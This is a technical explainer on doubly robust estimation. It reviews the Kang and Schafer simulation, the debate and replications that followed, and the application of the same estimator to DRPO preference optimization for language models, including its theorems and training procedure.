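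Weighted least squares has since gained some support. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) compares methods for estimating treatment effects in two simulation studies. Doubly robust methods protected against misspecification better than regression or weighting alone, and Zhang and colleagues single out regression weighted by the inverse propensity score. Weighted least squares may well beat the standard formula on other problems too, though the win for plain regression is less certain to carry over.

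### What happened when others repeated the simulation

Rare samples dominate the RMSE of the standard doubly robust estimator, so even 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure it. The *Comment* warns about this, and later reruns of the same design confirm it. Imai (2016) reports one rerun in the lecture slides *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score*, and Testa and colleagues repeated the whole design for a paper they revised in May 2026. The next table gives the RMSE with 1,000 people and both models wrong. The figures for the *Comment* are square roots of the mean squared errors it reports.

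| Run | Outcome regression | Normalized weighting | Weighted least squares | Standard doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Schafer | 1.72 | 12.10 | 3.33 | 157.21 |
| *Comment* | 1.70 | 11.49 | 3.33 | 83.95 |
| Imai | not shown | 12.71 | 3.30 | 1,370.91 |
| Testa and colleagues | 1.68 | 11.10 | 3.29 | 77.57 |

Results for the first three methods barely change from run to run, while those for the last vary by a factor of almost 18. The famous figure of 157 is therefore best read as "very large" rather than as a precise value. The ranking is much more reliable, because the standard doubly robust estimator came last of these four methods by a wide margin in every run.

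Testa and colleagues' median errors were also close to the original figures. For the standard doubly robust estimator, the median again rose with more data, from 4.03 with 200 people to 5.30 with 1,000. For regression, it fell from 2.27 to 1.18.

Testa and colleagues also tried methods that Kang and Schafer had not. Targeted maximum likelihood, another popular doubly robust method, had an RMSE of 5.63 with 200 people and 5.30 with 1,000. Their own remedy, adaptive correction clipping, had RMSEs of 3.81 and 2.16, much better than the standard formula but still worse than regression. They also tested weighting alone, keeping the wrong propensity model but stopping its estimates from getting too close to 0 or 1. This reduced the RMSE with 1,000 people from 11.10 to 1.91, which is strong evidence that the extreme propensities caused most of the error, more than the general quality of the model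 did.

The replication also covers confidence intervals, which Kang and Schafer left out. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. With both models wrong, the standard doubly robust estimator's intervals contained it in 92% of samples of 200 people but only 72% of samples of 1,000, even though their average width grew from 28 to 44. Regression's intervals were much narrower and contained the true value in 88% of the smaller samples and 82% of the larger ones.

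### What Kang and Schafer concluded

Kang and Schafer concluded that in at least some settings "two wrong models are not better than one". In the settings they had in mind, the respondents differ moderately from the nonrespondents, good predictors of the outcome are available, both models are roughly right, and some estimated propensities are close to zero. They added that no single example can represent all missing-data problems.

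In their earlier analysis of a clinical trial in which some patients dropped out, however, a doubly robust procedure did slightly better than one based on an outcome model alone. The outcome models in that trial explained only about half of the variance. The smallest estimated propensities in the two treatment groups were 0.14 and 0.07, so the largest weights were about 7 and 14, far below 17,068.

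Kang and Schafer did not recommend regression as a general replacement either. With 1,000 people, its bias was 56% of its standard deviation, and by their rule of thumb, confidence intervals begin to deteriorate at about 40%. The low coverage in the 2026 replication is consistent with that warning. In their reply to critics, they wrote that doubly robust estimators work well in many situations and that ignoring propensities is dangerous. They objected to routinely using estimated inverse propensities as weights. They preferred to use the propensities to find where an outcome model fits badly, and then to improve that model.

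## How far does that result generalize?

*Statistical Science* published Kang and Schafer's article with four comments and a rejoinder. The participants argued over what advocates of double robustness had promised and whether an equally reasonable simulation could have produced the opposite ranking, but nobody disputed the calculations.

### What "two chances" promised

In *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, Bang and Robins (2005) conceded that all models are misspecified in practice, so even a doubly robust estimate may be considerably biased. They still recommended the method for routine use, arguing that the bias will be small if either model is nearly correct, which gives the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inference about the mean of ...".

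Kang and Schafer read this as advice for people with two good but imperfect models. They thought their simulation was the kind of situation the method's inventors had in mind, since an analyst would have little reason to distrust either model.

James Robins, Mariela Sued, Quanhong Lei-Gomez and Andrea Rotnitzky replied in their *Comment* that the passage doesn't say a doubly robust estimator will beat regression when both models are moderately wrong. Robins and a coauthor had warned in 2000 that when the weights vary enormously, it may be better to fill in the missing values from an outcome model alone. Kang and Schafer answered that the 2005 article neither repeated this warning nor cited the paper that contained it.

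Much of the disagreement is over the word "nearly", because how accurate one model must be depends on the error in the other. An outcome error of 0.1 looks negligible, but with a weight error of 50 it produces a bias of 5. Very bad weights therefore require a more accurate outcome model, which makes the two chances less separate than the phrase suggests. Li and Shen (2020) still offer analysts "2 chances" in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effect*.

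Bang and Robins tested their estimators with both models wrong, using samples of 500 people. The next table shows how far the median estimate was from the true value. The last two rows come from one example, in which people could receive a treatment at two times.

| Quantity (true value) | Weighting | Regression | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with missing outcomes (1) | −0.29 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
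| Treatment effect (2) | +0.87 | −1.56 | +0.93 |
| Mean when people drop out in stages (11) | −3.48 | −4.99 | −2.51 |
| Repeated treatment, intercept (−1) | −1.26 | −1.60 | −0.99 |
| Repeated treatment, slope (20) | +1.74 | +1.24 | +1.29 |

The doubly robust estimate was either the closest or only slightly behind the better of the two simple methods. Kang and Schafer wrote that it beat both methods only in the example with repeated treatment, and only slightly. However, it beat them most clearly in the example with staged dropout.

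They had a stronger objection to the design. In the first example, the wrong outcome model explained 0.1% of the variance, so regression amounted to averaging the respondents' outcomes. In large samples, the estimated propensities all fell between 0.25 and 0.5, so the weights were between 2 and 4. The other examples also used only yes-or-no covariates in the propensity models, which helps keep propensities away from zero. These results are good evidence for double robustness when the weights are moderate, but they don't test it with extreme weights.

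### The same simulation with the groups swapped

Robins and colleagues suspected that Kang and Schafer's population favored regression, "whether due to unusual luck or to 'cherry-picking'". To test this, they kept the population and both wrong models but let the analyst see only the outcomes that had been hidden before. The true mean was still 210, but the respondents now averaged 220 instead of 200.

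With both models wrong, the root mean squared errors, calculated from the mean squared errors in the comment, were:

| Method | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 5.72 | 5.16 |
| Simple weighting | 6.37 | 2.54 |
| Normalized weighting | 5.00 | 3.97 |
| Standard doubly robust | 4.46 | 3.40 |
| Weighted least squares | 4.27 | 3.14 |

Regression now did worse than every doubly robust estimator tested. Its estimates were 4.97 too high on average, so it removed only half of the error from simply averaging the respondents' outcomes.

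The reason is again the covariate x₁ = exp(z₁/2). Outcomes rise steeply with x₁ when it is small and more gently when it is large. In the swapped data, most respondents have a high z₁, so a straight line fitted to them is too shallow and predicts outcomes that are too high for people with a low z₁. Kang and Schafer confirmed that the line overpredicted across the whole range of the missing group, so there were no underpredictions to offset these errors.

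The propensity model was just as wrong as before, but its errors did less damage. People with a very high z₁ are now almost certain to be observed, so their weights are close to 1 rather than in the thousands. When z₁ is low, x₁ flattens out near zero, and the model overestimates the chance of being observed. The weights there are too small, so the correction removes only part of the regression error. The correction reduced the bias from 4.97 to 3.07. The standard doubly robust estimator's variance was about 2, compared with nearly 7,000 in the same authors' run of the original simulation.

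The swap shows that regression's win depended on the example. With 1,000 people, the most accurate method in the table was instead simple weighting, which uses only the wrong propensity model. Because the most accurate method in both versions used a single wrong model, the swap does not show that two wrong models are better than one.

An analyst with real data would not know which version applied. Regression's error rose from 1.72 in the original version to 5.16 after the swap, while simple weighting's fell from about 204 to 2.54. Weighted least squares had errors of 3.33 and 3.14, so it was never the best method, but its worst error was smaller than the worst error of any other method in the table. This is a reasonable argument for using some doubly robust estimators as a safeguard, but not the standard formula, which failed badly in the original version.

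Robins and colleagues thought that when the weights vary greatly, analysts generally can't tell from the data which case applies, because too few observations carry the relevant information. They advised analysts either to give no estimate or to report how much the estimate changes across many different models.

Kang and Schafer were more optimistic. In the swapped data, their plot of the respondents' residuals against the estimated propensities clearly showed where the outcome model fitted badly. They then added a flexible function of the propensity to the regression, which reduced its error with 1,000 people from 5.16 to 2.77. That was better than any doubly robust estimator in the comment but worse than simple weighting. In the original simulation, however, similar functions had sometimes produced erratic predictions, and the cruder version they adopted did slightly worse than plain regression.

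### Was the example chosen to favor regression?

Kang and Schafer rejected the charge of cherry-picking. They had fixed their criteria before running the comparison, and they pointed out that they had never argued regression was superior. When no doubly robust method won, they were tempted to look for an example that showed the benefits of double robustness, but decided against it because that would have been cherry-picking.

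Kang and Schafer's account of how they built the example is convincing, but it doesn't show how typical the result is. They attribute regression's success to errors that cancelled, while Robins and colleagues attribute it to lucky extrapolation. Under either explanation, the model's fit to the respondents didn't guarantee a good estimate for everyone else.

Zhiqiang Tan discovered by accident that this success was fragile. While replicating the simulation for his *Comment*, he replaced z₂ with z₃ in the covariate x₄, making it (z₃ + z₄ + 20)². The wrong outcome model then fitted better. In one simulated sample, it explained 97% of the variance among respondents, and its fitted values had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the correct model.

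Yet the regression estimate got worse. With both models wrong and a sample of 1,000 people, its bias went from −0.85 to +2.2. Its RMSE was 2.67, compared with 1.55 for weighted least squares and 1.46 for a doubly robust estimator that Tan developed. The standard formula still failed, with an RMSE of 441, and its median error of 2.92 was higher than regression's 2.21.

A high correlation is a poor guide to the bias of an average, because it hardly changes when the predictions are slightly too high for everyone in the missing group, while the average shifts by the full amount. Tan also argued that faults are harder to detect in the outcome model than in the propensity model. The analyst knows everyone's covariates and who responded, and so can check the propensity model across the whole sample. The outcome model can be checked only where outcomes are observed, and it may be most wrong where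 there are almost none. Weighting produces large weights and a large standard error there, whereas regression extrapolates without any such warning. Tan agreed that two wrong models need not be better than one, but added that they are not "necessarily worse than one" either.

Kang and Schafer agreed that Tan's example shows how uncritical use of regression can mislead. The problem was visible in the same kind of residual plot, and adding a flexible function of the propensity lowered regression's RMSE to 1.27.

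Anastasios Tsiatis and Marie Davidian point out in their *Comment* that Kang and Schafer's population has few observed outcomes in one region of x, which ruins methods that use weights but hardly affects extrapolation from the regression. They note that one could just as easily construct a population in which the missing outcomes from that region would have changed the fitted line considerably, and regression would then do badly.

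Their statement of the theory also requires every true propensity to be above some fixed positive number, a condition the original example doesn't meet. Kang and Schafer defended their design by pointing out that no true propensity was zero, but with normally distributed characteristics the propensities can be arbitrarily close to zero. The simulation therefore tests the combined effect of two wrong models and of almost never observing parts of the population, which Kang and Schafer rightly said is common in practice.

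Robins and colleagues raised one further complication: ordinary regression is itself doubly robust in a limited sense. Least squares chooses its coefficients so that, among respondents, the residuals add up to zero when multiplied by any covariate or by a constant. If the weights w(x) are a linear function of the covariates, it follows that

Σ tᵢ w(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) = 0.

The doubly robust correction is then exactly zero, and the estimate equals the regression estimate. Regression is therefore consistent if the true inverse propensity, 1/e(x), is linear in the covariates, even when the outcome model is wrong. Few analysts would choose that propensity model, because it can imply probabilities above 1 or below 0. But this equivalence means that the original comparison was partly between linear weights, which grow slowly as a covariate increases, and logistic regression weights, which grow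 exponentially.

### Cases in which doubly robust estimates did better

In the clinical trial that Kang and Schafer had analyzed earlier, a doubly robust procedure also did slightly better than multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times with draws from an outcome model. The doubly robust procedure came from an article that Davidian and Tsiatis had written with a colleague. Kang and Schafer suggested that such modest gains are possible when the outcome model is not too strong and the propensities stay away from zero.

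McIsaac and Cook (2017), in *Statistical methods for incomplete data*, calculated the values that several estimators converge to when their models are wrong, for problems with binary outcomes and covariates, and ran simulations based on a breast cancer trial. Even with both models wrong, the doubly robust estimators often had smaller limiting biases than weighting, multiple imputation or a complete-case analysis, which leaves out everyone with missing data. With slightly wrong models, weighting and multiple imputation could be more biased than the complete-case analysis.

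This is useful evidence because a limiting bias doesn't depend on one unlucky sample. But binary data are a relatively safe setting. Predicted probabilities can't be wrong by more than 1, and a few binary covariates have no long tail where an estimated propensity can approach zero. The finding probably generalizes better to problems with bounded outcomes and moderate weights than to Kang and Schafer's population.

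The comparisons from 2026 are also mixed. Doubly robust methods mostly did better in those by Zhang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, but Testa and colleagues reproduced the original failure.

### Do flexible models solve the problem?

Greg Ridgeway and Daniel McCaffrey, statisticians at the RAND Corporation, blamed logistic regression for the extreme weights. In their *Comment*, they reran the simulation with a boosted model, an early machine-learning method that sums many small step functions. The steps keep the estimated propensities fairly flat at the edges of the data, where a logistic curve continues toward 0 or 1.

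They gave the boosted model the same transformed covariates and left the wrong outcome model unchanged. The next table shows each doubly robust estimator's RMSE divided by regression's, so a figure below 1 means the estimator beat regression. For the last column, they also added an interaction, 20z₁z₂, to the true outcome, which made the outcome model more seriously wrong.

| Propensity model | Estimator | Original outcome | Added interaction |
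|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Standard doubly robust | 51.3 | 139.2 |
| Logistic | Weighted least squares | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Boosted | Standard doubly robust | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Boosted | Weighted least squares | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Changing only the propensity model took the standard formula from doing far worse than regression to doing slightly better, though the gain was only about 10% with the original outcome. This is perhaps the most useful result in the exchange, because it shows that even the standard formula can work in Kang and Schafer's population.

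Kang and Schafer objected that the larger gain came from an unfair comparison, in which the propensity model was flexible and the outcome model was not. In their samples of 200 people, the product x₁x₂ always strongly predicted the outcome. Adding it to the regression removed nearly all of the bias and made regression about as accurate as the best doubly robust estimators that Ridgeway and McCaffrey had tried. Ridgeway and McCaffrey had anticipated this reply. They argued that searching for a better outcome model lets analysts pick the version that produces the result they want, whereas analysts can build a propensity model before looking at any outcomes.

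The modern response is to make both models flexible. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed this into a general method called double machine learning, published in 2018. The analyst splits the data into parts, fits both models on all but one, calculates the doubly robust terms on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Because no model predicts outcomes it was trained on, overfitting doesn't make its residuals look too small. The method relies on rate double robustness, so both models may be wrong as long as their errors shrink fast enough.

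This reply works well against the original simulation, where the covariates contain nearly all the information needed to recover the hidden characteristics. Flexible models could therefore learn both true functions from enough data. The simulation's models were wrong only because the analyst used simple formulas.

The argument fails when the errors don't shrink, or shrink too slowly. Even a flexible model can't recover an important variable that nobody recorded, and its absence may also violate the missing-at-random assumption. When the covariates are complete, the number of parameters still can't grow too fast. Robins and colleagues note that their large-sample results can still hold if this number increases with the sample size n, but only if it increases more slowly than √n, so a dataset 100 times larger allows less than 10 times as many parameters. Tsiatis and Davidian add that the usual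 theory may no longer apply if an analyst assumes only that the true functions are somewhat smooth.

Small propensities are another difficulty because a model that predicts response very well can still give terrible weights. Developers often fit such models by minimizing the average logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model for assigning low probability to what happened. Where the true propensity is 0.5, an estimate of 0.6 raises the expected loss by about 0.020 and gives a weight error of 0.17. Where the true propensity is 0.01, an estimate of 0.001 raises the expected loss by only 0.014 but gives a weight error of −9. Training therefore penalizes the first error more, even though the second distorts the weight far more. Ridgeway and McCaffrey instead tuned their boosted model by checking how well the weights balanced the covariates between the groups, which may be part of why it did so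 well.

### When is the correction likely to do harm?

A correction reduces regression's bias only if it has the opposite sign to the bias and is less than twice its size. The next table applies this rule to weighted least squares, with both models wrong and 1,000 people. The correction is the average weighted least squares estimate minus the average regression estimate.

| Version of the simulation | Regression bias | Corrections that would help | Actual correction |
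|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Schafer | −0.84 | Between 0 and +1.68 | −2.15 |
| Groups swapped, Robins and colleagues | +4.97 | Between −9.94 and 0 | −2.16 |
| Changed covariate, Tan | +2.2 | Between −4.4 and 0 | −2.75 |

The correction was about the same size in all three versions and always lowered the estimate. It helped in two versions and hurt in the third, depending almost entirely on how biased the regression estimate was before the correction.

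A good outcome model therefore makes the correction more likely to do harm. If regression is already nearly unbiased, few corrections can improve it, and almost any mistake in the correction makes it worse. A good model here is one whose errors average out over the people whose outcomes are missing. Tan's outcome model left much more bias to correct than the original one, even though it fitted the respondents better.

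Extreme weights are the most visible warning sign. In Tsiatis and Davidian's experience, a few small estimated propensities can make these methods perform poorly. The largest weights were about 4 in Bang and Robins's first example and 14 in the clinical trial, and doubly robust methods held up in both. In the original simulation, one weight reached 17,068.

The estimator does worst when the outcome model has large errors for people whose propensity is underestimated, as in the original simulation. After the swap, both models were again wrong for the same people, this time those with a low z₁, but the propensity model overestimated their propensities, so the correction was too small instead of far too large. Analysts usually give both models the same covariates, often in the same form, which makes the models more likely to be wrong for the same people.

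## How does doubly robust preference optimization work, and what has been proved?

DRPO uses the same standard doubly robust formula that failed badly in Kang and Schafer's simulation, but applies it to pairs of responses instead of survey answers. Xu and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

### Estimating total preference

The quantity to estimate is total preference,

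p*(π) = E[ g*(y, y′) ], with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref.

Both responses answer the same prompt x, which the formulas omit. A policy identical to the reference policy has a total preference of ½. The definition doesn't involve a hidden reward, so it still makes sense when human choices violate Bradley–Terry. If Bradley–Terry holds, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest total preference.

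For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy writes each half the time, while π writes A 80% of the time. People prefer A to B 70% of the time and choose at random between two copies of the same answer. The two policies give the same answer in 50% of cases. In 40%, π writes A and the reference policy writes B, and in the other 10%, π writes B and the reference policy writes A. The true total preference is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.56. The preference model, however, might estimate a 90% chance that people prefer A to B, instead of 70%.

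For a record with responses y₁ and y₂, the direct method gives

½ { E_π[ĝ(y, y₁)] + E_π[ĝ(y, y₂)] },

where E_π is the average over new responses y drawn from π. This makes no use of the human labels, except that a developer may have used some to train ĝ. In the example it gives 0.62, which is too high because ĝ overrates A.

Importance sampling uses the labels and ignores ĝ. Let z be 1 if the person preferred y₁ and 0 if they preferred y₂, and write ŵ(y) for the estimated importance ratio π(y)/π̂_ref(y). Each record then contributes

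½ [ ŵ(y₁) · z + ŵ(y₂) · (1 − z) ],

which is half the importance ratio of whichever response won. With a correct reference policy, the ratio is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A wins 60% of all comparisons in the dataset, counting those between two copies of A, so the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

The doubly robust estimate averages the following function over the dataset. It is equation 8 in the article by Xu and colleagues:

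ψ = ½ { E_π[ĝ(y, y₁)] + E_π[ĝ(y, y₂)] } + ½ [ŵ(y₁) − ŵ(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)].

The part before the plus sign is the direct estimate, and the rest is the correction. The residual z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) measures how far the label is from the preference model's prediction. Suppose a record compares A with B, and ĝ predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.9. If the person chose A, the residual is 0.1 and the correction is ½ × 1.2 × 0.1 = +0.06. If the person chose B, the residual is −0.9 and the correction is −0.54. The direct estimate is the same in both cases.

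These corrections would average zero if A won 90% of the time, but A wins only 70% of the time, so they average −0.12. Half of the records compare A with B. The other half have a correction of zero because their two importance ratios are equal. The overall correction is therefore −0.06, which lowers the estimate from 0.62 to the true value of 0.56.

### Where the two errors multiply

Assume for now that ĝ(y, y′) + ĝ(y′, y) = 1, so that the preference model's predictions agree when the responses trade places. The same steps as in the survey problem then give the bias of the estimate:

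bias = E[ (ĝ(y, y′) − g*(y, y′)) · (1 − π_ref(y) / π̂_ref(y)) ],

again with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref. As before, the bias vanishes if either model is correct.

The next table uses the same wrong preference model as the example but varies the estimated chance that the reference policy writes A. The true total preference is 0.56 throughout.

| Estimated chance of A (true value 0.5) | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
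|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.43 |

With an estimate of 0.4, both models are wrong, but the doubly robust estimate is the closest of the three. With an estimate of 0.2, the doubly robust estimate is further off than the direct method's. It also falls below ½, so π looks worse than the reference policy even though people prefer π. Training that relied on this estimate would move away from the better policy.

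### The training objective and its assumptions

To train a policy, DRPO maximizes the doubly robust estimate minus the usual penalty:

maximize over π: p̂_DR(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π̂_ref).

The estimated reference policy appears in both the importance ratios and the penalty. An error in the ratios affects the estimate itself, while an error in the penalty only changes which policy training stays close to and has less effect as β shrinks.

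The theory treats the records as independent, with both responses drawn from the same reference policy. It also relies on three main assumptions:

- **Bounded importance ratios.** Neither π/π_ref nor π/π̂_ref may exceed some fixed number. This is the counterpart of keeping propensities away from zero. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If π makes each of 100 tokens just 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is already about 130.
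- **Auxiliary models independent of the data.** The developer must fit ĝ and π̂_ref on other data, or split the dataset and rotate the parts as in double machine learning.
- **A policy class of limited complexity.** The set of policies that training can choose from, written Π, must have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) index v, a measure of how many different patterns the set can fit.

Xu and colleagues call the independence assumption mild. A developer can always meet it by splitting the data, but each model is then trained on fewer comparisons.

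### How accurate is the estimate?

Theorem 2 concerns a single fixed policy. It gives the mean squared error of the estimate from n records as

SEB + O( ‖ĝ − g*‖ / n ) + O( ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ / n ) + O( ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖² · ‖ĝ − g*‖² ).

SEB is the semiparametric efficiency bound, roughly the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The double bars mean the root mean squared error over responses from the reference policy, and O(·) means "at most a constant times".

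The two middle terms are extra variance from imperfect auxiliary models, and they disappear as the dataset grows. The last term is the squared product bias. It has no n in the denominator, so more comparisons reduce it only if they improve one of the models. If either model is correct, this term is zero and the whole error goes to zero as the dataset grows. If both models' errors shrink, and their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the total approaches the SEB.

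The constant in that last term matters. To see where it comes from, rewrite the bias as an average over responses that the reference policy wrote:

bias = E[ ŵ(y₁) · (ĝ(y₁, y₂) − g*(y₁, y₂)) · (π̂_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) − 1) ].

If the importance ratios never exceed 100, the bias is at most 100 times the product of the two typical errors, and the squared bias is at most 10,000 times the product of their squares. The main text treats the bound on the ratios as a constant and omits it from the formula, but the proofs in the appendix include it.

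Leaving out the constant makes it easy to miss underestimates of π_ref, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake. Suppose π̂_ref is ten times too low for some response. The relative error π̂_ref/π_ref − 1 is then −0.9, which looks moderate, and no underestimate can take it below −1. But the importance ratio is ten times too large, which shows up only in the constant. The slides *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, reduce the error further to the difference π̂_ref − π_ref. For a response with a probability of one in a million, even a tenfold mistake barely changes that difference.

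### How good is the trained policy?

Theorem 5 compares the trained policy π̂ with the best policy in Π. The gap between their total preferences is

O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g*‖ ).

The β term comes from the penalty, and the terms with v come from choosing among many policies with limited data. The product of the two errors appears again, but without the squares because the gap is not a squared quantity.

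Training picks the policy with the highest penalized estimate. That policy's estimate may be too high, and the best policy's may be too low. The proof therefore bounds the gap between their true values, apart from the penalty, by twice the largest estimation error for any policy in Π. This is why the theorem needs bounded importance ratios for every policy in Π, not just the one training selects.

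If either auxiliary model is correct, the gap goes to zero as the data grow, provided that β also goes to zero. With a fixed β, the bound never falls below a multiple of β. The complexity terms can also make the bound too large to be useful. A language model with a billion parameters probably has a VC index far above the 100,000 or so comparisons in a large preference dataset, in which case the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. So the theorem shows how the sources of error combine, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular trained model is close to the best one.

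Theorem 7 compares DRPO with PPO and DPO when Bradley–Terry holds. It measures the gap in expected reward, and it adds the assumptions that rewards are bounded and that Π contains the policy with the highest expected reward. The upper limits are:

- DRPO: O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖r̂ − r*‖ )
- PPO: O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖r̂ − r*‖ )
- DPO: O( exp(−c/β) + β⁻¹ √(v/n) + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ ), where c is the smallest difference in reward between the best response and the second best.

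PPO's limit includes the whole reward error, and DPO's includes the whole reference-policy error, while DRPO's includes only the product of the two. If both errors shrink like n^(−0.2), then, ignoring constants, each is about 0.1 with 100,000 comparisons and their product is about 0.01, which gives DRPO a clear advantage. If the errors don't shrink, and the constants are equal, DRPO's limit is below PPO's only when the reference-policy error is less than 1, and below DPO's only when the reward error is less than 1.

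These are upper bounds, and a smaller one doesn't prove that a method performs better. Xu and colleagues argue, however, that the bounds for PPO and DPO are tight in some settings. With linear rewards and normally distributed prompts, for example, PPO's actual gap grows in proportion to the reward error. That supports the claim that errors in one model can hurt PPO or DPO directly, but it doesn't show which method performs best on real language models.

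The DPO result also assumes that every response has at least some fixed minimum probability, greater than zero, under both the true and the estimated reference policy. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different 100-token responses, so the least likely has a probability of at most about 10^(−470). The proof divides by the fixed minimum, which can be no larger than this, so the comparison with DPO is informative about rates of improvement but not about the size of the gap at any realistic sample size.

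### A condition that is easy to miss

The product formula assumes that ĝ(y, y′) + ĝ(y′, y) = 1. The proof of Theorem 2 needs this too, although Xu and colleagues don't list it among their assumptions. Without it, equation 8 can be biased even when the reference policy is exactly right.

Suppose that π̂_ref is correct. Weighting y₁ by its importance ratio makes it count like a draw from π, so ŵ(y₁) · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)] has the average

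E[ g*(y, y′) − ĝ(y, y′) ].

In the other half of the correction, the ratio ŵ(y₂) makes y₂ count like the draw from π. But the residual is still z − ĝ(y₁, y₂), with y₂ in second place, so the average is

E[ g*(y′, y) − ĝ(y′, y) ] = E[ 1 − g*(y, y′) − ĝ(y′, y) ].

Adding half the difference between these two averages to the direct estimate gives

E[ψ] = p*(π) + ½ E[ ĝ(y, y′) + ĝ(y′, y) − 1 ].

The last term is zero if the two predictions always sum to 1. A Bradley–Terry model meets this condition because σ(a − b) + σ(b − a) = 1. A language model judge may not, since such judges often favor whichever response comes first. If a judge is otherwise perfect but always adds 0.05 to the first response's chance, its two predictions sum to 1.1 and equation 8 is 0.05 too high. The direct estimate has the same bias, and the correction removes none of it because the residual averages −0.05 for every pair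 and the two importance ratios enter with opposite signs and cancel.

Equation 8 is ½ too low on average when ĝ is set to zero, so it does not become importance sampling, although Xu and colleagues say their estimator does. Setting ĝ to ½ everywhere satisfies the condition and gives importance sampling plus a term that averages zero. Their test with a wrong preference model could not have exposed the problem, because that model produced random numbers between 0 and 1, and two such numbers sum to 1 on average.

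DRPO's training procedure avoids the condition. It adds a swapped copy of every record, so that (y₁, y₂, z) also appears as (y₂, y₁, 1 − z). Swapping alone would not help, because equation 8 has the same bias on the copies as on the originals. The procedure also simplifies the correction, so that each copy uses only the importance ratio of the response in first place. Averaged over the two copies, the correction becomes

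½ { ŵ(y₁) · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)] + ŵ(y₂) · [(1 − z) − ĝ(y₂, y₁)] }.

Now each ratio multiplies a residual in which its own response comes first. With a correct reference policy, both halves average E[g*(y, y′) − ĝ(y, y′)], which cancels the bias of the direct estimate. The result is therefore unbiased for any ĝ, including the judge that favors the first response. When the two predictions sum to 1, this version is identical to equation 8. A developer can instead keep equation 8, run the judge in both orders, and replace ĝ(y, y′) with ½[ĝ(y, y′) + 1 − ĝ(y′, y)].

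### How the training works

For each record in the doubled dataset, the current policy writes a few new responses y* to the prompt. Xu and colleagues used three per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue. The procedure then minimizes the average of

−½ { ĝ(y*, y₂) · log π(y*) + sg[ clip(ŵ(y₁)) · (z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)) ] · log π(y₁) } + β · (estimated KL penalty),

where the terms with y* are averages over the new responses.

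The term with y* comes from the direct method. It pushes up the probability of each new response in proportion to that response's predicted chance of beating y₂. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the net effect is to shift probability from responses with lower predicted chances to those with higher ones.

The term with y₁ is the correction. In the earlier record, ĝ gave A a 90% chance and the person chose B. The original copy has a residual of −0.9 and makes A less probable, while the swapped copy has a residual of +0.9 and makes B more probable. If the person had chosen A, the residuals would have been +0.1 and −0.1. The unexpected label therefore has nine times the influence that the expected one would have had, before the importance ratios are applied. The direct term still raises the probability of A, so the two terms push the policy in opposite directions until they balance.

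"Clip" means replacing any ratio outside a chosen range with the nearest limit, so that a single record can't dominate an update. "sg" stands for "stop gradient", which means that during training the software treats everything inside the brackets as a fixed number when it calculates how a small change in the policy would affect the loss. If no ratio is clipped, this leaves the gradient of the correction unchanged. If a ratio is clipped, ordinary differentiation would give a gradient of zero, because a clipped ratio stays constant under small changes, and the record would have no effect. With the stopped gradient, the record still has an effect, scaled by the limit instead of the full ratio.

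The clipping range is [0.04, 2.5], and these numbers are most likely the limits themselves, though the notation is ambiguous. The formula sets the limits at 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, while the description of the algorithm calls [ε₁, ε₂] the clipping range. Read literally, this would give limits of 0.96 and 3.5. Nearly every ratio below 1 would then become 0.96, so training would barely distinguish a response that π now almost never produces from one it produces as often as before. Xu and colleagues describe the range as wide, which fits limits of 0.04 and 2.5 much better. With those limits, training treats a response that π is 500 times as likely to produce as if it were only 2.5 times as likely, which makes updates steadier but changes what the estimator converges to.

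The penalty also differs slightly from the one in the objective. The loss halves the preference terms but not the penalty, so the chosen β of 0.04 has the effect of 0.08 in the original objective. And the penalty uses the estimate

π̂_ref(y*)/π(y*) − 1 − log[ π̂_ref(y*)/π(y*) ],

which averages to KL(π ‖ π̂_ref). But if the software treats the sampled responses as fixed when it differentiates this expression, the average gradient is that of KL(π̂_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The two divergences nearly coincide when the policies are close. When they are far apart, the reversed version penalizes π more for abandoning responses that the reference policy often writes.

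### Other robust and debiased methods

Other recent methods correct preference data with similar tools, but not all methods called "robust" are doubly robust. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) protect against sparse and noisy comparisons by preparing for the worst case, subtracting the estimated uncertainty in each response's reward before choosing a policy. The method assumes Bradley–Terry, and its guarantee requires the true rewards to lie within the estimated margins. It isn't doubly robust because it has no second model that could make up for a wrong reward model.

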